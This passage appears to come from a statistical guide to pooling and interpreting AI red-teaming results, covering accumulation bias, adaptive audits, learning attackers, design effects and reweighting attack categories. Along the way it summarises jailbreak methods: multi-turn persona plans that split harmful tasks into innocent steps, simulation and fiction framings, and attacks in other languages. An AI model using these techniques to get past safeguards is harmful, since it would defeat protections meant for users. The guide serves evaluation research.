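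The researchers then applied a conventional meta-analysis at the 5% level to the series that reached a given length. It wrongly found an effect in 10% of series with two studies, 23% with three, 40% with four and 53% with five. They chose extreme probabilities to make the problem visible, so these figures don't estimate the error rate of real meta-analyses. But the bias appears whenever a study's result affects the chance of another one. Ter Schure and colleagues point out that it can also understate an effect. Researchers may see no need for a third trial if the first two agree, but run more if they disagree. Larger series of trials of an effective treatment will then include too many that missed its effect.

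The same thing could easily happen in red teaming. Suppose a developer commissions a campaign of 100 attempts and pays for a second one only if the first has at least three successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the developer will pay for a second campaign about 8% of the time. When that happens, the pooled rate across the two campaigns averages 2.1%, even though nobody has hidden or altered any data.

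If the true rate is 1%, the first campaign's e-value, using the sceptic's bet on 3%, averages 7.3 in the 8% of cases that lead to a second campaign and 0.46 in the other 92%, so its average over all cases is 1. A developer that follows its own series from the start therefore has at most a 5% chance of its e-value ever reaching 20, however it decides whether to run further campaigns.

An analyst who gathers only pairs of campaigns from many developers lacks this protection, because those pairs start with an average stake of $7.30. As ter Schure and Grünwald stress, the error guarantee covers all series together, including those that ended after one study. Guarantees for series of a particular length require Bayesian methods and a realistic prior for how often the hypothesis is true. The reasons for launching studies cancel out of the likelihood ratio, just as ignorable stopping rules do. ALL-IN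 also widens the interval without changing the estimate, so the 2.1% would remain too high.

Accumulation bias differs from publication bias, where researchers complete a study but others never see it. In accumulation bias, each study is an unbiased sample once someone has decided to run it. If teams leave out campaigns *because of* their results, the remaining campaigns are no longer unbiased samples, and the e-values lose their guarantee. Suppose that many teams follow C's rule against a model with a true rate of 1%, and publish only if their e-value is above 1. About 42% would publish, with an average e-value of 1.9. The product of the e-values from five published campaigns would average about 27, and with enough campaigns it would be certain to pass 20. No choice of bet fixes this. Corrections for unpublished results, covered in a later section, need assumptions about what is missing.

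### Testing whether an audit will find a weakness

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what a search for a system's weak spots can establish when the auditor chooses the cases and decides when to stop as the search proceeds. Such a search can't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a standard, such as 85% correct. They then test two hypotheses:

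- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system is not robust.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases and will choose only failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

At each step, the auditor picks a group of inputs, draws a case from it at random and scores the system's answer. The model's null hypothesis is that accuracy meets the standard on every large enough group. To test it, the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is below the standard, and rejects the null at the 5% level if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. Because the null covers all these groups, the auditor can switch between them freely without resetting the stake.

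The paper compares four ways of betting. The simplest always bets on the same accuracy, a set distance below the standard. The second adjusts the bet as results come in. The other two modify these by splitting the initial stake among bets that start at different times. An auditor may need many cases to find the weakness and would lose money in the meantime, so the staggered starts keep some money available for when the auditor finds a failing group. Combining adjustable bets with staggered starts worked best in the experiments.

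Testing the auditor's null is harder because its truth depends on future cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before case m. Suppose an auditor has a budget of 40 and, after 30 cases, has found only groups that meet the standard. A second auditor could have the same record and then find a failure mode on case 40, which would make the null true for that auditor. Their records match until then, so a test can't reject the null more often for the first auditor than for the second. A test that limits false rejections to 5% therefore has at most a 5% chance of correctly rejecting the null before the budget is reached.

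When the audit reaches its budget of m cases, the auditor starts a second bet, that the chosen groups *do* meet the standard. Passing an audit therefore takes more than m cases. The audit ends when either stake reaches 20. Both tests can use the 5% level without a correction for multiple testing, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

### How many cases an audit needs

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated results for the AI system. They set the standard at 85% and tested four versions of the system. Three had a weakness in chemistry, with an accuracy of 25–40% in the most severe version and 60–77% in the mildest, and the fourth had no weakness. They ran 100 simulated audits for each setting, each with a budget of 40 and a limit of 250 cases. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

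An auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after as few as 15 to 25 cases. The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that learned from each result where the system was weak. It did better than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often missed the weakness and passed the system. When there was no weakness, the adaptive auditor needed more cases than the fixed plans to pass the system, because it was better at finding the groups with the lowest scores.

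The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted 28 categories of information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the standard of 83%. The team ran 40 audits with the same budget and a limit of 400 cases. The adaptive auditor had no advance information about each category's accuracy, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and the combined betting method again did best. A third experiment, on bird photographs with simulated errors, showed similar trends.

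Samples this small are enough only when true performance is far from the claimed level. If a group's true accuracy is 60% and the standard is 85%, the best bet grows by about 20% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 16 cases. If the true success rate of attacks is 3% and the claimed limit is 1%, the best bet grows by only 1.3% per attempt and takes about 230 attempts to reach 20. Red teams that look for rare failures should expect to need a sample closer to 230, even if they know where to look.

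### Passing a weak audit

The two nulls can't both be true, but both are false when a system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy doesn't find. Rejecting the auditor's null is then statistically correct, and the system passes despite its weakness, as often happened with the fixed sampling plans. The rejection shows only that at least one of the groups chosen from case m onwards met the standard.

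Zhou and colleagues prove that passing would certify the whole system if the auditor were certain to home in on a failing group whenever one existed and the budget grew without limit. Some learning algorithms have this property in theory, but that doesn't show how good an auditor is after 40 cases. Zhou and colleagues also warn against claiming general robustness from tests with a weak auditor. A developer who reports a pass should therefore say who or what the auditor was, and preferably show that it can find known weaknesses in other systems. All the auditors in the experiments were automated, so the results don't show how well human red teams would do.

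Red teams also tend to write their own attacks instead of drawing cases at random from a defined group. Zhou and colleagues accept that a failure mode found this way may be rarer than the chosen threshold, and that finding none is evidence only about the kinds of cases the auditor can generate. A single ingenious prompt may reveal a serious vulnerability but represent almost none of the system's normal inputs. That would matter for security, but it wouldn't refute a claim that the system performs well on every group that makes up at least 5% of its use.

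## Attackers who learn and systems that change during testing

The pooled rate of 1.06% for campaigns A to D assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success, p. That is reasonable if a script draws prompts at random from a fixed list, but not if a tester reads each refusal and tries something different, or if the developer fixes each weakness as the testers report it.

### Why the chance of success changes

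Reusing a successful attack can raise a tester's chance of success on the next attempt about a hundredfold. In the Gray Swan competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. The organisers removed exact duplicates from their counts, but an attack with one altered word still counted as new. One template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, appeared with small changes in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and 9 models.

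Even so, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would with a constant p. The clearest exceptions were Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, where successes came much faster once participants found widely reusable templates. But most models faced between 130 and 160 people, who could switch scenarios freely. The total could rise steadily even if individuals were learning a lot, provided that people who had mastered one scenario moved on to a harder one.

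Within a conversation, each turn builds on the ones before it. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that a model that has answered one harmful question may go on to answer follow-up questions, so five harmful replies in one conversation may amount to a single success. Scoring only the last reply can miss earlier successes. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) examined conversations in which a judge had counted at least one reply as a jailbreak. The final reply did not count as one in 3.9% to 37.5% of these conversations, depending on the attack method, judge and benchmark.

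A higher success rate over several turns doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% within five, and attributes the increase to adaptation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real independent attempts would do somewhat worse because some goals are harder than others, so learning may explain part of the increase. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

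The target system can change too. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated attacker in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a tournament between attacking and defending teams. The attacker's score on one measure fell from 10.8% to 7.8% after the first round, partly because the defenders had become more resilient.

### Equal skill, different lengths

Suppose that practice raises a tester's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points per attempt, so that it is 0.01% on the first attempt, 1% on the hundredth and 3% on the three-hundredth. Two testers with this skill attack the same model. On average, one reports a success rate of 0.5% after 100 attempts and the other reports 1.5% after 300. Both rates are correct averages over the attempts made, but the estimand now depends on the length of the campaign.

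Patches can have the opposite effect. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success until one succeeds. The developer then patches the model, and the chance drops to 0.5%. The measured success rate will average about 1.5% in a campaign of 50 attempts and about 0.9% in one of 200. Neither figure matches the model's rate before or after the patch, so the analyst should split the log at the patch and treat the two parts as tests of different target systems.

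The stopping factor still cancels in these examples, provided that the decision to stop depended only on the log, but the totals no longer contain all the evidence. If attempt i has its own chance p_i, the likelihood is the product of p_i for every success and 1 − p_i for every failure, so it depends on which attempts succeeded. Campaign A's published totals don't show whether its three successes came on, for example, attempts 10, 20 and 30 or attempts 180, 190 and 200. These two logs are equally probable with a constant p, but for the tester who improves with practice, the second is about 1,200 times as probable as the first.

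### One trial or a hundred

Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, basing each on the last, has run only one trial. A second independent trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the attempts as separate trials.

The argument concerns how well a whole campaign's result separates an unsafe model from an acceptable one. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign then has a 10% chance of failing if the model is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is acceptable, so a failure shifts the odds by a factor of 9 towards acceptable. This calculation doesn't use the number of attempts in the campaign. The evaluator needs to know both success rates, and Kaur proposes measuring the rate for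 unsafe models on a reference model known to have the harmful capability.

In the running example, this rule discards much of the evidence. It counts three successes (A, B and C) and one failure (D) in four trials. But B and C were going to continue until they succeeded, so they would eventually have succeeded against almost any model. Only the time they took is informative, and the rule ignores it. That leaves one informative success and one informative failure from 660 attempts. Kaur's unit works best when every campaign has the same fixed budget, because the success rate then has a clear meaning as the share of campaigns of that length that succeed.

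Kaur is right that the binomial formula doesn't fit adaptive attempts. However, correlation between attempts usually reduces the information in a campaign without reducing it to a single trial. The *design effect* measures the loss. Suppose attempts come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between any two attempts in the same group. If the attempts were independent, the number of successes in a group would have variance m × p(1 − p). Correlation adds r × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

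m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. With m = 25 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of attempts. Kaur applies this to groups of benchmark prompts written from the same template, but the groups could equally be campaigns.

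Kaur's one-trial rule is the extreme case r = 1, in which each group counts as one trial regardless of size. With r = 0.1, a campaign of 100 attempts gives as much information as about nine independent attempts, and no campaign can give more than ten independent attempts would. A developer with money for another thousand attempts would then learn more by hiring new testers than by extending the current testers' contracts.

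Even a small r matters when campaigns are long. Suppose r is 0.01 for campaigns A to D. If their average success rate is 1%, their underlying rates have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Their 660 attempts would then provide about as much information as 226 independent attempts. Four campaigns with seven successes in total are far too few to estimate r, so an analyst would have to try several values.

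Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials. For 25 attempts with an average success rate of 1% and r = 0.1, a beta-binomial model, in which the rate varies between groups according to a Beta distribution, gives an 88% chance that all 25 fail. Treating the attempts as independent gives 78%, and using the effective sample size of 7.4 in the same formula gives 93%.

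### Fitting a curve to the time of first success

The design effect treats all attempts in a campaign as interchangeable, so it can't show whether the attacker improved. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the time until the first jailbreak, using survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers apply to events such as death or relapse.

Their automated attacker, STING, invents a persona and a plan that splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. It then pursues the plan for up to ten turns, adapting to the target's replies. If the plan fails, STING tries another, up to ten in all. Talokar and colleagues recorded which plan first succeeded for each of 176 prompts. The *discovery curve* Dis(s) is the probability of a success by plan s. The *hazard* h(s) is the chance that plan s succeeds if all earlier plans failed. The two are related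 by

1 − Dis(s) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(s))

The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* calculates this curve from campaigns of different lengths. Suppose ten campaigns begin. Two succeed within 50 attempts, four run out of budget at attempt 50 without a success, and four continue, of which two succeed by attempt 100. Counting successes gives four in ten, or 40%. The estimator multiplies the chance of no success in the first 50 attempts (8/10) by the chance of no success in the next 50 (2/4), then subtracts the product from 1, which gives a discovery rate of 60%. This is valid if the four campaigns that ended early had the same prospects as those that continued. It fails if their testers instead gave up because the model seemed robust, which is called informative stopping.

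In Talokar and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Next was the easiest of five models to jailbreak and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest, and this ranking was stable regardless of how many plans STING had tried. They also estimated how the language of the attack changed the hazard, comparing languages within each harmful task so that differences in task difficulty would cancel out. Against Gemini 3 Flash, attacks in Urdu had between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard of attacks in English. Against Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had between 0.44 and 0.74 times the English hazard, mainly because the model used its Telugu tools imperfectly.

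A falling hazard is hard to interpret. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that its attacks on the model Gemma 2 9B had succeeded for 64% of prompts after one turn, 80% after two and 81% after three. The hazard was therefore 64% on the first turn, 44% on the second and 6% on the third. The attacker need not have become worse, because attacks succeed on the easiest prompts first and the hardest remain for later turns. A mixture of goals with different but constant success rates always produces a falling hazard. A rising hazard therefore suggests that attackers are learning, but a falling one doesn't rule it out. Running a second attacker on the same goals, without memory of earlier attempts, would help separate learning from differences in difficulty.

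Other researchers have fitted curves to repeated attempts by an attacker who doesn't learn. In Feng and colleagues' model, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved after N attempts is proportional to N^(−α) when N is large. If that share is 40% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, it will be about 16% after 1,000. Researchers disagree about the curve's shape. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a single Beta distribution could not fit the data, because attempts nearly always succeeded on some goals but only rarely on many others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also rejects a clean power law and assumes that success rates follow a log-normal distribution across prompts.

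In the running example, a discovery curve could use C's first success at attempt 40 and D's 300 attempts without one. A and B published only totals, so nobody can tell when their first successes occurred. Publishing the attempt number of each success would fix this.

### An attacker that repeats itself

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracks an attacker as it learns. In each of three runs, a language model repeatedly wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and was trained to produce more attacks like those that had worked. A second model was trained to refuse the successful attacks. By round 12, when training stopped, attacks for the same goal had lost 37% to 39% of their original diversity. The study measured diversity by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The criterion for a clear loss of diversity had not been met at round 4 or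 round 8. Part of the loss came from attacks becoming longer; among attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

Over the same period, the attacker's median success rate rose from 4% in the first three training updates to 40% in the last three. The rate across all 110,592 attacks was about 25%, which is too high for the untrained attacker and too low for the trained one. Stopping the runs early would have produced a much lower figure for the same attacker, defender and training method.

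As the attacks became less diverse, those that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Thousands of late successes may therefore expose the same weakness, and one patch might stop most of them. The late failures also provide little evidence about styles of attack that the attacker had abandoned. Pooling these counts with those of a more varied campaign would give most of the weight to one heavily repeated style.

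*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) ran three variants once each to look for the cause of the attacks' loss of spread. By the twelfth update, the attacks had lost 50% of their spread when the defender never changed and 11% when the defender was learning too. By the twenty-fourth update, the loss was between 45% and 48% in both variants. Changes to the defender therefore seem to have delayed the loss, although one run per variant is weak evidence.

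The follow-up also measured how much attempts depended on each other. Tava matched each attack with the most similar one from the previous update. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. In a separate check of the three original runs, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates. Tava cautions that these 72 results are not independent, because they come from only three attackers, each developed from its own earlier versions.

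### Bias from following what works

Testers who favour promising attack styles collect more data on those styles than on others. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under common rules for doing this, the observed success rate of every style is too low on average. Testers drop a style that starts with bad luck, so its low rate stays in the record, but they keep using one that starts with good luck, and its rate falls back towards its true value.

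Their smallest example has three attempts. A tester tries styles 1 and 2 once each, then repeats whichever did better, choosing style 1 in a tie. If both styles have a true success rate of 20%, the observed rate will average 18.4% for style 1 and 13.6% for style 2. Style 2's average is lower because it gets a second attempt only if its first succeeds and style 1's fails.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that reporting a style because it did well pushes the reported rate upwards, as stopping on a success does. If a tester tries two styles once each, both with a 20% success rate, and reports only the better result, the reported rate will average 36%. A campaign that does all these things could be biased in either direction.

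Shin and colleagues also prove that, for each style, the expected number of successes equals its true rate times the expected number of attempts, even when earlier results determine which style comes next and when testing stops. In the three-attempt example, style 2 averages 0.232 successes in 1.16 attempts, which is exactly 20%. Dividing each style's total successes by its total attempts over many campaigns therefore removes almost all of this bias, as it does for teams that stop on a success.

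This works only if the style's success rate is constant, so it doesn't help when testers get better at using that style. It also doesn't give a meaningful rate for all styles or goals together, because that rate depends on which ones the testers favoured. In *RedTWIZ*, one automated planner directed 27% of its attacks at ransomware and another planner directed 11%, although their overall success rates were within a percentage point of each other. Nie and colleagues also consider estimating rates from data not used in the search. A red team can do this by choosing its best attack, then running it again on fresh samples.

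### Campaigns that depend on one another

Kaur's definition of an independent trial rules out any shared state, but separate campaigns often share people, attacks or software. In the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single participant. If one of those participants later joined a bounty and a private red team, all three campaigns would probably include the same attack.

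Published attacks can also make the results of separate campaigns dependent, even if their testers have never met, because every later campaign can start with those attacks. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the competition's other models between 44% and 81% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found high transfer between models in another large competition and warned of correlated failures.

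Automated attackers create a similar link. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested an attacker that learns which combinations of instructions work. After training against Llama 3 70B, one version succeeded in 31.2% of trials against Mistral 7B, compared with 36.3% for a version trained against Mistral itself. Two firms that use the same trained attacker may therefore repeat much of each other's work, even if they never exchange results. AI agents that run in parallel could also share discoveries through files or a network connection that their operators overlooked. Their results would then not be independent, so operators should check the access logs before counting each agent as a separate campaign.

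The design effect applies to whole campaigns as well as to attempts. If the results of four campaigns have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the four provide as much information as 1.6 independent campaigns. The correlation is usually unknown, and it can't be estimated from four campaigns.

One campaign's influence on another is easier to handle when it appears in the records. Suppose B's team read A's log and began with A's best attack. An analyst with both logs can treat B as a continuation of A and model how the chance of success changed. The betting test against a 1% limit also remains valid, but the developer's claim must then cover attackers who know about earlier successes. If the claim covers only attackers without that knowledge, B's results don't test it.

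A campaign can be designed so that attackers' learning does not distort a comparison. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a campaign in which 40 people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of computing effort. The organisers hid the level from the testers, randomised the order and rotated testers between batches. The testers could still learn, but no level should have systematically faced more experienced attackers than the others. To let others pool its results, each team should also publish which testers and automated attackers it used, which exploits they knew at the start, and when the developer changed the model.

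## How the choice of attacks limits what can be pooled

A success rate is an average over the attacks someone chose to try, even if no attacker learns and the system never changes. Red teams choose attacks they expect to work, so their attempts are not a random sample of what users or criminals type. The pooled 1.06% for campaigns A to D is the success rate for the mix of attacks those four teams happened to run. Adding a fifth team with different habits would change this rate even if the model stayed the same.

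To use such a rate, a reader has to know which distribution of attacks it should describe. The target could be ordinary use, where almost every request is harmless, as with OpenAI's figure of 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. It could be a specified population of attackers, such as everyone who tries to get malware from the model in a given year, with each attempt counted equally. Or it could be the worst case, meaning the success rate of the best attack available to someone with stated knowledge and resources. One model could easily have rates of 0.01%, 2% and 60% on these three targets without any conflict between them.

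Developers already measure several targets separately. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports evaluations on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, on resampled internal traffic from coding agents, and on cases that users flagged. It also reports results on difficult conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that these error rates don't represent average traffic. An average of all these error rates would not estimate the error rate for any particular population of prompts.

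The problem is worst when testers get only broad instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, points out that people then learn which parts of the attack space the team covered only afterwards, if at all. The chapter recommends writing a test specification in advance that lists attack categories and sets a minimum number of attempts in each. Those categories also make it possible to convert a result from one target to another.

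### Reweighting by category

Suppose a campaign spends 20% of its attempts on category X, where 1% succeed, and 80% on category Y, where 10% succeed. Its overall success rate is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

The developer is worried about a population of attackers who make 90% of their attempts in X and only 10% in Y. With the same success rates in each category, the rate for that population is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

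Counting each attempt in X 4.5 times (0.9/0.2) and each attempt in Y 0.125 times (0.1/0.8) gives the same answer. Weighting observations by the inverse of their probability of being sampled is the idea behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how ecologists use it to correct surveys that search more intensively wherever they have already found something, and calls for similar corrections in software testing.

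To reweight attempts, the analyst needs a record of each attempt's category or of the probability with which the tester chose that attempt. An automated attacker can log these probabilities even if they change as it learns. The analyst then weights each attempt by its target share divided by its probability at the time it was chosen. Human testers seldom choose attacks with known probabilities, so the analyst has to reweight their attempts by category.

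The success rate within each category must also be the same in the campaign and in the target population. Suppose the campaign's attempts in Y came from experts, while the attackers in the population are amateurs who succeed 2% of the time in Y. The true rate for the population is then 1.1%, but reweighting would give 1.9%. Finer categories, such as ones that separate skilled from unskilled attacks, help but leave fewer attempts in each.

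Finally, every category in the target population needs some attempts. If the campaign had included no attempts in X, the population's rate could be anything from 1% to 91%, depending on how often attacks in X succeed. A handful of attempts would not narrow this much. A campaign of 500 attempts would have included 100 in X, with about one success, and most of the uncertainty in the 1.9% estimate would come from having so few successes there. The 500 attempts would estimate the population's rate about as precisely as 226 attempts drawn directly from the population.

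When two campaigns share categories, an analyst can pool the counts within each category and then apply the target weights. Comparing campaigns within categories may also explain why they disagree. If every attempt in A and D had the same chance of success, all three successes would fall in A only 6% of the time. But suppose A made 150 of its 200 attempts in Y, D made only 10 of its 300 there, and all three successes were in Y. If the two campaigns had the same success rate in Y, all three successes would fall in A 82% of the time, so the results would no longer appear to conflict.

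The pooled rates are 3 in 160 for Y and 0 in 340 for X. For the developer's population, these give an overall rate of 0.19%, compared with 0.6% from the raw totals. However, an analyst who can invent categories after seeing the results can explain away almost any disagreement, which is another reason to fix the categories in advance.

### When the choice of attacks is ignorable

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that determines which data are missing. Attacks that a red team never tried are missing data in this sense. For likelihood and Bayesian methods, the analyst can ignore the process if the chance that a value is missing depends only on data the analyst has and the process has no other connection to the unknown quantities.

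As with stopping rules, choices that depended only on the log drop out of the likelihood. For a campaign with one success in 100 attempts in X and 40 in 400 attempts in Y, what remains is

p_X × (1 − p_X)^99 × p_Y^40 × (1 − p_Y)^360

So a team may move from X to Y because Y is producing more successes, and the analyst can still estimate both rates from this likelihood. Ignorable selection doesn't justify using the raw total of 41 in 500, because the likelihood contains p_X and p_Y separately and the analyst still has to combine them using the target population's weights. P-values and confidence intervals need stronger conditions than ignorability, as they do with stopping rules.

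Selection is not ignorable when testers choose attacks using information they don't record. Suppose a tester drafts ten prompts in category Y, sends the one that looks most promising and deletes the rest. If the tester has good judgement, the recorded success rate for Y will be higher than the rate for all ten drafts, and the log doesn't contain the data needed to calculate the difference. Skilled red teamers are paid to pick promising attacks, so analysts should expect selection not to be ignorable in their results. Testers could measure the effect by keeping the drafts and running a random sample of them.

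### Clean benchmarks and real users

A result on one distribution of prompts places no limit on the failure rate for another unless something links the two. Kaur proves this with a model that fails only on one set of prompts, which the test almost never samples but users almost always send. For example, suppose a model fails on every request in a certain language. If one benchmark prompt in 10,000 is in that language, a test of 520 prompts will find no failures 95% of the time. If 99% of users' requests are in that language, the failure rate in use will be 99%.

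A linking assumption can restore an upper limit on the users' failure rate. If no kind of prompt is more than L times as common among users as in the test, the users' failure rate is at most L times the test's. In the example with X and Y, L is 4.5 and the campaign's failure rate is 8.2%, so the users' rate is at most 37%. Their actual rate is 1.9%, but no lower limit can be guaranteed without the separate rates for X and Y.

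Kaur also measured how far two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from 9,089 real queries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries on a measure based on word frequencies, and 0.19 and 0.055 on a measure that uses a neural network to compare meanings. On measures that compare whole distributions, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Similar results on both benchmarks therefore wouldn't show that either represents ordinary use.

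As Kaur says, these measurements only compare the benchmarks with a sample of ordinary use, and an attack benchmark ought to look different from that. It might still resemble what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic to compare it with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar success rates, so the distances can't supply the L in a linking assumption.

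### Prompts that broke an earlier model

Developers often build tests from past failures, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 prompts once each on its current model, and each prompt has a 10% chance of causing a failure. About 100 do, and the developer keeps those as a test set. The current model failed on all of them the first time, but if the developer runs the set again on the same model, only about 10 will cause a failure. A new model with the same weaknesses would also fail on about 10%, and the developer could report a drop from 100% to 10%.

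Real prompts differ in strength, and the strong ones are more likely to be selected. Suppose 900 of the prompts have a 5% chance of success and the other 100 have a 55% chance, so the average is still 10%. The test set will contain about 45 weak prompts and 55 strong ones, and the old model will fail on 32.5% of them when retested. In general, if p is a prompt's chance of success, the expected rate on a retest is the average of p² divided by the average of p, with both averages taken over all the original prompts.

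Retesting the old model alongside the new one removes the effect of lucky attempts, but the test set still consists of prompts that suit the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the new model is just as vulnerable overall, with 100 strong prompts out of the 1,000, but its 100 are unrelated to the old model's. It will fail on about 10% of the test set, against 32.5% for the old model, and will look three times as safe.

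Such weaknesses may be specific to one model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared small models trained on 25 mixtures of data. In all 25, models with the same pretraining seed, which sets the random choices made in training, were more alike in their vulnerability to harmful prompts than models trained on the same data with different seeds. If the seed matters in such small models, two generations of a commercial model could differ much more, although the study didn't test that.

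Older research on language-understanding benchmarks shows how strongly filtering can affect scores. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) removed the examples that models found most predictable. The RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from over 90% to 66.2% on one dataset and 77.7% on another. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering with a stronger model lowered the scores of every model tested. On two datasets, most scores ended up between 35% and 45%, so a few examples could change the models' ranking.

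Filtering can also favour the models used for it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Models from those families then scored higher on safety than three models from other families, which averaged 6.17. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.03 to 2.11 points. The filter may have caused this difference, or the five families may be safer.

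A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the old one should therefore test both on fresh prompts chosen without using either model's results. The old failures are still useful for checking whether particular fixes worked. When pooling, an analyst should keep results on filtered prompts separate, because the filter changes the success rate within each category and reweighting can't undo that.

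### A precedent from software testing

Software engineers met the same problem in *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats this as a survey of wildlife, in which each input is an animal and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new with the Good–Turing estimator:

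chance of something new ≈ (number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs)

If 12 behaviours appeared exactly once in 1,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 1.2%. Any of the 1,000 inputs could have come last, and in 12 of those 1,000 cases the last input would have shown a behaviour that no earlier input had.

The estimate applies only to the fuzzer that generated the inputs. Böhme's example is a compiler fuzzer that generates programs with loops more often, because loops have revealed more bugs in the past. The estimates are valid for that fuzzer on the compiler it tests, as long as the way it chooses inputs stays fixed. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from users who try software before its release. There the formula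 estimates the chance that the next user encounters an unknown bug, which can't be estimated from a fuzzer's inputs.

The formula needs data that count every encounter with a bug. A curated list with one entry per bug makes every bug seem to have occurred exactly once, and so do red-team reports that describe each vulnerability once. The formula is also an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value just 53% of the time.

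Most modern fuzzers are adaptive. A *greybox* fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, much as a red teamer builds on a partial success. In one of Böhme's experiments, the number of program paths found seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 after almost six hours. Then the fuzzer suddenly found many more, and the estimated total eventually rose to 5,408.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) describe *adaptive bias*, in which the chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign. They define *residual risk* as the risk that a campaign with no errors so far would find one if it ran a little longer. Estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate this risk for adaptive ones, so reaching the level of safety they suggest might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

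Suppose, for example, that each red-team attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a partial bypass of the model's safeguards, and that one in 20 attempts succeeds once the team has it. If the team hasn't found the bypass after 5,000 attempts, the log will probably show no successes. Yet the team has a 63% chance of finding it in the next 10,000 attempts, after which successes will be common.

The formula can also give an estimate that is too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program whose hundredth run enters a rarely used branch and reaches over a thousand new pieces of code. Dividing the 1,021 pieces seen exactly once by 100 runs gives 10.2, which can't be a probability. The paper's method instead counts the *runs* that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. Similarly, a conversation that exposes ten related failures should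 count once.

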